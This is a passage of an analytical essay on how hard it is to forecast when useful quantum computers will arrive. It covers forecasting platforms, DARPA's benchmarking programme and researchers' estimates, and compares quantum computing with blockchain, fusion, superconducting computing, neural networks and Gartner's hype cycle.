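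Forecasters normally show their skill over many predictions. A skilled forecaster who gives each of 70 unrelated events a one-in-seven chance should see about ten of them happen. Quantum computing has few events to forecast, and most of them depend on one another, so a forecaster's record in this field can't show much about their skill for a long time. A forecast that gives a date without a probability is easier to judge. PsiQuantum forecast that it would have a million qubits in 2025, and it did not.

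In the same year as Mosca's note, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier withdrew his forecast that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, in an update to Schneier on Security's *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (2015) made after readers commented. He wrote that the US National Security Agency was acting as if the machines would come much sooner, and that he was deferring to its expertise. But the agency had announced a plan to change its encryption, not a forecast of when the machines would arrive. Schneier's original range, 2045 to 2055, is still in the future and contains Sevilla and Riedel's median.

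### Forecasting platforms

On public forecasting websites such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability or a range of dates for a question with written rules. The site combines the entries into one forecast, updates it as people revise them, and scores each person once the outcome is known. Unlike a survey, the forecast can change within days of a new result. Bashir (2025) reported in November on the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto that the Metaculus forecast for a quantum computer factoring an RSA number had moved from 2052 to 2034.

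Bashir linked the new date to the threat to cryptocurrencies, but the question is about an easier task, factoring any one of the RSA numbers, a published list of challenges. The smallest, which classical computers factored long ago, has 100 decimal digits, compared with 617 for RSA-2048. Since the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the length, factoring the smallest would take less than 1/200 as many gates as factoring RSA-2048. A quantum computer could therefore settle the question years before it could read anyone's encrypted messages.

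An 18-year jump in the forecast date is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that forecasters responded sensibly to the lower resource estimates of 2025 or that the previous forecast was poorly supported. Scoring makes forecasters careful on questions that end within months, because they soon learn from their mistakes, but nobody has yet had that feedback on a question that may not end until 2034.

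### DARPA's test

DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful fault-tolerant machine "much faster than conventional predictions" (DARPA, 2025). The test is whether the value of the machine's computations can exceed its cost by 2033. DARPA says the participating companies are not competing, so several can pass or all can fail.

The programme has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts six months and pays up to $1 million, a company describes a machine that it could plausibly build in the near term. In Stage B, the company spends a year on a detailed research plan that covers the risks. In Stage C, according to IBM (2026), independent experts test the company's hardware and examine its engineering and designs to determine whether the company can build the machine.

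DARPA chose the first companies after reading proposals and hearing day-long presentations. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *DARPA’s quantum benchmarking push*, counts 16 in Stage A, plus two from an earlier DARPA programme. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists 11 companies in Stage B by November of that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that in October 2026 Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C, which Atom Computing says is worth up to $300 million.

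DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative has some advantages over surveys as a forecasting method. Its experts see private data and examine particular machines, and the question they answer has a deadline and a test of usefulness. But DARPA publishes little beyond which companies advance, and it does not attach probabilities to these decisions. A company's absence from the list is also hard to interpret, because the companies started at different times and DARPA expects more of them to advance. In March 2026 it also reopened the first stage to newcomers, as DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) announced.

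The programme also affects the outcome it is meant to predict, because receiving $300 million to prove its design makes a company more likely to finish the machine by 2033. This doesn't make the test less useful to the government, but if a company succeeds, nobody will know whether the "conventional predictions" were wrong about the technology or only about its funding.

### What researchers were saying in 2026

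In April 2026 Scott Aaronson, who had spent two decades criticising exaggerated claims about quantum computers, warned that a code-breaking machine was plausible by about 2029. According to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), he was passing on what hardware experts now expected, and he urged organisations to change their encryption immediately. The warning is more credible because Aaronson has no record of promoting early dates, but it is weaker as independent evidence because he relied on the judgement of people who build the machines, many of whom work for companies that have promised large machines by 2029.

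IBM's published plan provides a check on that date. Starling, due in 2029, would have about a sixth of the logical qubits that the elliptic-curve attack needs. Blue Jay, IBM's first machine large enough for the attack, is not due before 2033. A code-breaking machine in 2029 would therefore require either a company several years ahead of IBM's plan or another large cut in the requirement. Neither possibility is absurd, given how often the requirement has fallen.

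In the same year, William Oliver gave Scientific American a central estimate of about 20 years, whereas Aaronson was warning about a risk. Someone could consistently believe that a code-breaking machine will probably arrive around 2046 and that there is a 10 percent chance of one by 2030, but a reader who sees only the years would think that one of the two statements must be badly wrong.

Alaina Green declined to name any year. One expert in the 2024 survey said an estimate is hard to make because very few engineering projects have overcome technical challenges of similar difficulty, which leaves little to compare this one with.

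## Comparison with blockchain, fusion and other technologies

People often compare quantum computing with other technologies, though few engineering projects closely resemble it. Critics mention blockchain, which companies promoted heavily in the late 2010s with few lasting results outside cryptocurrency, or nuclear fusion, which physicists have been promising since the 1950s. Optimists mention neural networks, which most researchers had given up on before they succeeded. Each comparison fits quantum computing in some respects, but none helps much in estimating when a useful machine will arrive.

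### Who compares it with blockchain

LaRock (2018), who worked for the software company SolarWinds, wrote in *Why quantum computing could be bigger than blockchain* that everyone was calling quantum computing the next big thing in business technology, "even bigger than Blockchain if such a thing is possible". LaRock also warned that it would take some time to get from theory to reality.

Some years later, BusinessTech's *Quantum Computing and Godmother’s Milk and Honey*, a column from South Africa, used the comparison as an insult. It describes blockchain, generative AI and quantum computing as a series of stories, with promoters moving to the next when the last loses its appeal. The columnist may be right about promoters, but more than a billion people now use AI, so a technology that promoters take up in this way can still turn out to be useful.

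Olivier Ezratty, a French consultant who wrote an ebook on quantum technologies, made a more careful comparison in *Mitigating the quantum hype* (2022). He reviewed more than a dozen heavily promoted technologies, asking what each had oversold and why it succeeded or failed. He blamed the slow adoption of blockchain on complicated, incompatible systems, which kept a common network from forming as it had for the web. If blockchain failed, he wrote, the reasons would probably be economic, legal or social rather than scientific, whereas quantum computing might fail because nobody can make the machines large and reliable enough.

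Ezratty also compared funding. Blockchain start-ups raised $4 billion in the second quarter of 2021, about as much as quantum start-ups had raised in total. Governments in developed countries funded a great deal of quantum research and almost no blockchain research. He concluded that the quantum field was "relatively sane and solid compared to other technology hypes". The differences he lists are real, though he makes his living partly from the quantum field.

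Critics of quantum computing and blockchain complain that investors paid before there was anything to use. Scientific American's *The Quantum Gold Rush* describes venture capital flowing into quantum companies with little to sell, some of which were marketing algorithms for hardware that did not exist. Blockchain software, however, ran on ordinary computers, so customers could try it and decide whether they wanted it.

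### What blockchain delivered

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of. They add entries in batches called blocks, and each block includes a short code calculated from the block before it. Changing an old entry would change every later code, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. People who don't trust one another can therefore share a record without putting anyone in charge. Bitcoin has worked this way since 2009.

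The Australian stock exchange, ASX, attempted one of the most ambitious uses of distributed ledger technology, which includes blockchain, outside cryptocurrency. In 2016–17 it began replacing CHESS, which had settled its share trades since about 1994, with a system that used this technology. It was due to launch in April 2023. On 10 February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well", but its staff had rated it at the highest level of risk since 21 December 2021, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court penalises Australian share market operator over misleading statement* (2026). They had also opened the first test system with fewer functions and lower performance than planned.

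ASX warned of a delay six weeks after that statement. In November 2022 it stopped work and wrote off A$245–255 million. ASX (2022) reported that the consultancy Accenture had reviewed the software, judged it 63 percent complete and could not say when it would be finished. Accenture found that ASX's requirements interacted with the ledger in complicated ways, which made the system hard to scale and keep stable. It also criticised how ASX and its supplier worked together.

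ASX dropped the distributed ledger and started again with a different design. The first part of the new system went live on 20 April 2026, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), a statement from the Australian regulator ASIC. That July, a court ordered ASX to pay the $20.5 million penalty after the company admitted that its February 2022 statement had been misleading.

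ASX wanted a new settlement system and is still building one, so lack of demand does not explain this failure. The ledger proved harder to fit to a real exchange than ASX had expected. It may also have offered little benefit, because an exchange that already keeps the official record has less need for a technology designed to work without a record-keeper. Other exchanges have done better with smaller plans. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* cites Deutsche Börse and Switzerland's SIX Digital Exchange, which both run blockchain systems less complex than the one ASX attempted.

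TradeLens, a blockchain platform for sharing shipping documents, is a clearer case of missing demand. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched it in 2018, and by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it, according to ABI Research. In November 2022 Maersk announced that it would shut the platform down by the end of March 2023 (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*). Maersk said the platform was viable but the whole industry had not joined. Blockchain was supposed to remove the need for trust, but analysts quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* said that shipping companies distrusted a product that a competitor partly owned.

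CoinDesk's *World Economic Forum Survey Projects Blockchain 'Tipping Point' by 2023* reported that 57.9 percent of respondents to a 2015 World Economic Forum survey expected a tenth of world economic output to be stored on blockchains by 2025. All cryptocurrencies together were worth about $2.08 trillion in late November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of a year's world output. They were worth more in 2025, but still far less than a tenth of world output.

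The research firm Gartner published two forecasts in 2019 that are hard to reconcile. In July, Gartner (2019) expected blockchain to add slightly more than $176 billion of business value by 2025 and over $3.1 trillion by 2030. In October, Gartner (2019) repeated the 2030 figure but expected half of it by 2025, about $1.55 trillion, or nearly nine times the July figure. The two 2025 figures may measure different things, but together they gave companies little basis for planning. Nobody keeps statistics on "business value", so the error in the 2025 forecasts can't be measured.

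Cryptocurrencies did find users, most of whom hold them in the hope that the price will rise. Stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar, also found users. They were worth around $320 billion in total in June 2026, when the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, called their use "modest" and concentrated in crypto trading (The Full FX's *BIS* (2026)). In BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the bank's economists think stablecoins have some potential to make payments faster, but that current designs fall short as money.

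Headline figures can overstate a technology's ordinary use. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* puts reported stablecoin transactions at up to $35 trillion a year, but finds that only $390 billion of the 2025 total was real payments. That is about 1 percent of reported transactions and 0.02 percent of all payments worldwide. The rest was mostly trading, internal transfers and automated processes. Payments are growing quickly from this small base.

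Supporters think blockchain is only now starting to become useful. In *A digital economy at an inflection point*, Waliczek (2026) wrote for the World Economic Forum that companies were moving from experiments to full-scale use. Blockchain already has some business use, since some exchanges run blockchain systems, and its record may look better in ten years.

### The two records side by side

| | Blockchain | Quantum computing |
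|---|---|---|
| Does the device work yet? | Yes, since 2009 | Only on a small scale; no machine can run a long, useful program |
| What limits it? | Mostly demand, and rivals' reluctance to share a system | Physics and engineering first, then the small number of suitable problems |
| Is there an agreed test of success? | No | Yes for code-breaking; disputed for other uses |
| Has anyone proved a strong benefit in theory? | Strangers can share a record without an operator, but this doesn't show that most businesses gain from it | Shor's algorithm factors quickly, though nobody has proved that classical computers can't |
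| Who bears the losses? | Buyers of cryptocurrencies, shareholders, and firms that prepared for abandoned systems | Shareholders, large technology companies and taxpayers |

Quantum computing resembles blockchain most closely in how it was promoted. In both fields, vendors and consultants told companies to start early or fall behind, and companies responded with pilot projects. IBM sold both technologies to businesses. Ezratty calls the quantum promotion a way of getting a foot in the customer's door, and notes that consultants were presenting business cases for machines that did not yet do anything useful.

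Market forecasts in the two fields also resemble each other. Ezratty's explanation is that analysts ask technology managers when they will start spending on something new, and the managers, who don't know and don't want to look slow, give vague but optimistic answers. The analysts then forget that most technology budgets hardly grow. In 2016 the research firm IDC forecast a $162 billion market for virtual and augmented reality in 2020, and the actual market was about $16 billion. Forecasts for quantum computing have the same problem, with added scientific uncertainty, so BCG's estimate for 2040 also deserves suspicion.

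A failed pilot can reveal more about demand for a blockchain product than about demand for quantum computing. TradeLens worked and most of the largest carriers used it, but the industry as a whole still did not want it, which is strong evidence of weak demand. A bank that gives up after trying a quantum algorithm on a noisy 100-qubit machine has learned almost nothing about whether it would want a reliable one. An outsider can judge whether a blockchain project is succeeding by counting its users, but for now the error rate of a quantum computer's logical qubits is a more informative measure of its progress.

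Blockchain is a better guide to some proposed quantum uses than to others. Banks and delivery firms have little to gain from a quadratic speedup, so they might turn down a working quantum computer, just as shipping companies turned down the blockchain platform TradeLens. Code-breaking is different, because an intelligence agency has no other way of doing it and would want a quantum computer.

When a blockchain project fails, private investors and customers bear most of the losses. *Federal Court grants ASX shareholder interim leave to sue former director* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Australian court gave an ASX shareholder interim permission to sue a former director over alleged approvals of funding for an abandoned blockchain system. Quantum computing also puts public money at risk. *Is quantum the next layer on top of AI?* (Berman, 2026) describes about $2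 billion of US government support for several quantum companies, half of it proposed for IBM. Taxpayers could lose that money even if every company is honest and the physics is sound.

### Fusion

Ezratty thinks quantum computing has more in common with other scientific promises than with digital fashions. He wrote that predicting when fusion will produce electricity is about as hard as predicting when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048. A fusion plant would heat light atoms until they merge and release energy. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

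On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small capsule of fuel, and the capsule released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity, so the reaction released about 1 percent of the energy the facility used. If a power plant turned 40 percent of the heat into electricity, the capsule would have to release about 240 times as much energy just to run the lasers. Later shots have released much more energy, including 8.6 megajoules in one shot in 2025, and newer lasers waste less electricity, but a power plant would also have to fire several times a second, all day.

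Google's Willow experiment resembles the fusion experiment that achieved "net energy gain". Both passed a threshold that physicists had been aiming at for decades, and both remained very far from anything a customer could buy. The term "net energy gain" also misleads, as "quantum advantage" does, because most people would assume it accounts for all the electricity the experiment used.

Fusion shows that a field can have sound physics, steady progress and serious funding for 70 years without producing a product. But fusion has an advantage over quantum computing because people already buy electricity. A fusion plant only has to supply it cheaply enough, whereas a quantum computer needs buyers with problems that suit it.

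### IBM's superconducting computer

IBM has tried before to replace silicon with superconducting circuits. From the 1960s its researchers worked on a non-quantum computer made of Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that were much faster than the transistors of the time and gave off very little heat. The junctions had to be kept at about four degrees above absolute zero. IBM cancelled the project in 1983. The switches worked, but the researchers had trouble making the machine's fast memory chips, and silicon chips had improved so much in the meantime that the finished computer would have had too small an advantage over them.

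This is the best historical parallel for the danger of competition from classical computing. Suppose a new kind of computer is ten times faster than silicon at everything, and silicon doubles in speed every two years. The lead disappears in less than seven years, so a project that takes ten years would finish too late. Classical work on FeMoco suggests that quantum chemistry may have a similar problem.

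IBM's work on Josephson junctions is a poor parallel for factoring, because only a much better classical algorithm, not faster silicon, could match Shor's algorithm. The work was also not wasted, since the superconducting qubits that IBM and Google now build are circuits based on these junctions.

### Neural networks and expert systems

Optimists about quantum computing cite neural networks as a technology that recovered from early disappointment. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this simple kind could not learn certain basic distinctions, such as whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even. Many researchers thought the proof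 applied to all neural networks, and funding largely stopped. Networks with more layers can learn these distinctions, and a practical method of training them became widely known in 1986. Ezratty dates the real comeback to 2012, when better algorithms could run on powerful graphics processors from Nvidia.

The early quantum sceptics made a similar mistake. They were right about machines without error correction, as Minsky and Papert were right about simple networks, but people were wrong to apply either result to the whole field.

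But neural networks also had advantages that quantum computers lack. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, so gamers had paid for the hardware before AI researchers needed it. No large industry buys qubits for another purpose. Small neural networks were also useful, and banks used them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, while small quantum computers have no comparable practical use.

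Expert systems are a less encouraging example from the same field. These programs applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies sold them in the 1980s, and start-ups built special computers to run them. Collecting the rules proved difficult, and the special computers could not keep up with ordinary processors, so the start-ups collapsed. Ezratty thinks this kind of AI has still not recovered. Some AI researchers who lived through that collapse expect quantum computing to suffer a similar "winter", with deep cuts in funding, but they could just as easily have cited neural networks to predict success.

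### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner's general model of such rises and falls is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that dates from 1995. Expectations climb from a first trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when, according to Gartner, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. They recover as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off when it becomes mainstream. Gartner says a technology often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, and that some "fall off along the way".

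Quantum computing has moved much more slowly. Quartz, citing the National Academies study, reports that it appeared on Gartner's list of emerging technologies 11 times between 2000 and 2017, and that each time Gartner placed it at the earliest stage and more than ten years from commercial use. That timing has been correct for every listing old enough to check. Forecasting "not yet" takes little skill, but Gartner's forecast served its customers better than most of the dates companies were giving.

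Since then Gartner has moved quantum computing along the curve. Ezratty placed it at the peak in 2022. In October 2021 a Gartner analyst expected ten more years of hype, according to *Quantum reality check* (Combs, 2021). Gartner's *What CIOs Need to Know About Quantum Computing Readiness Now* puts reliable fault-tolerant systems five to ten years away. It also says that quantum computers available over the internet are already helping with supply chains and molecular modelling, which is misleading because ordinary computers still do both jobs better.

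Ezratty's more basic objection is that the curve adds together public excitement and technical maturity, which have no common unit. The curve also assumes that a technology will eventually succeed, although many don't. Personal computers spread from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s without any trough, while flying cars are still in theirs. And because the time axis has no scale, people can always claim that a technology stuck for 30 years is on its way to recovery.

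Michael Mullany, an investor, checked 20 years of Gartner's charts against what happened. Icon Ventures, which published his review, says the predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post about the review, reports that many of the technologies died. Others made progress when nobody was paying attention, and Gartner missed some major ones even while they were becoming mainstream. The review tests Gartner's choice and placement of technologies more than the shape of the curve. Testing the shape would require measuring expectations for each technology every year, including the ones that vanished.

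Ezratty's own alternative forecast is easier to check. He wrote in February 2022 that quantum computing could face two decades of slow, uncertain progress unless researchers made significant breakthroughs within five years. Google's 2024 demonstration of error correction below the threshold is a good candidate for such a breakthrough, but he did not say in advance what would count, so he could still defend the forecast either way.

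### What a fair comparison would need

All these examples are weak evidence because the people who cite them already know how each technology turned out, or where it stands today, and can pick the one that suits their argument. *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (Das Sarma, 2022) shows that an analogy settles little even when everyone accepts it. Aviation took more than 60 years to get from the Wright brothers to jumbo jets. Quantum computing might now be at the stage of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the first jets around 1940, or Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of a flying machine. Das Sarma does not know which, and thinks nobody else does.

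A base rate, the share of similar technologies that succeeded, would be better evidence than any single case. A fair base rate has to start from a list written before the outcomes were known. Gartner's old charts are a possible starting point, although they leave out technologies that Gartner never noticed. The researcher would keep only the entries that resembled quantum computing at the time, for example those with accepted physics, working laboratory devices and no product, and would have to define success for each one before looking up what happened.

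Unfinished technologies make the success rate harder to estimate. Suppose the list has 20 comparable entries, of which five succeeded, seven were abandoned and eight, like fusion, are still in development. Counting the eight as failures gives a success rate of 25 percent, and leaving them out gives 42 percent. Neither is right, since some of the eight may yet succeed. Even if all 20 outcomes were known, five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

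Shor published his algorithm in 1994, so quantum computing has already gone 32 years without a useful machine. A forecaster therefore also needs to know what share of technologies still unfinished at that age succeeded in the following ten years. Very few technologies keep their funding for 32 years without a product, so the sample would probably be much smaller than 20. With so few cases, a forecaster could rule out extreme confidence in either direction but could not choose between 2035 and 2050.
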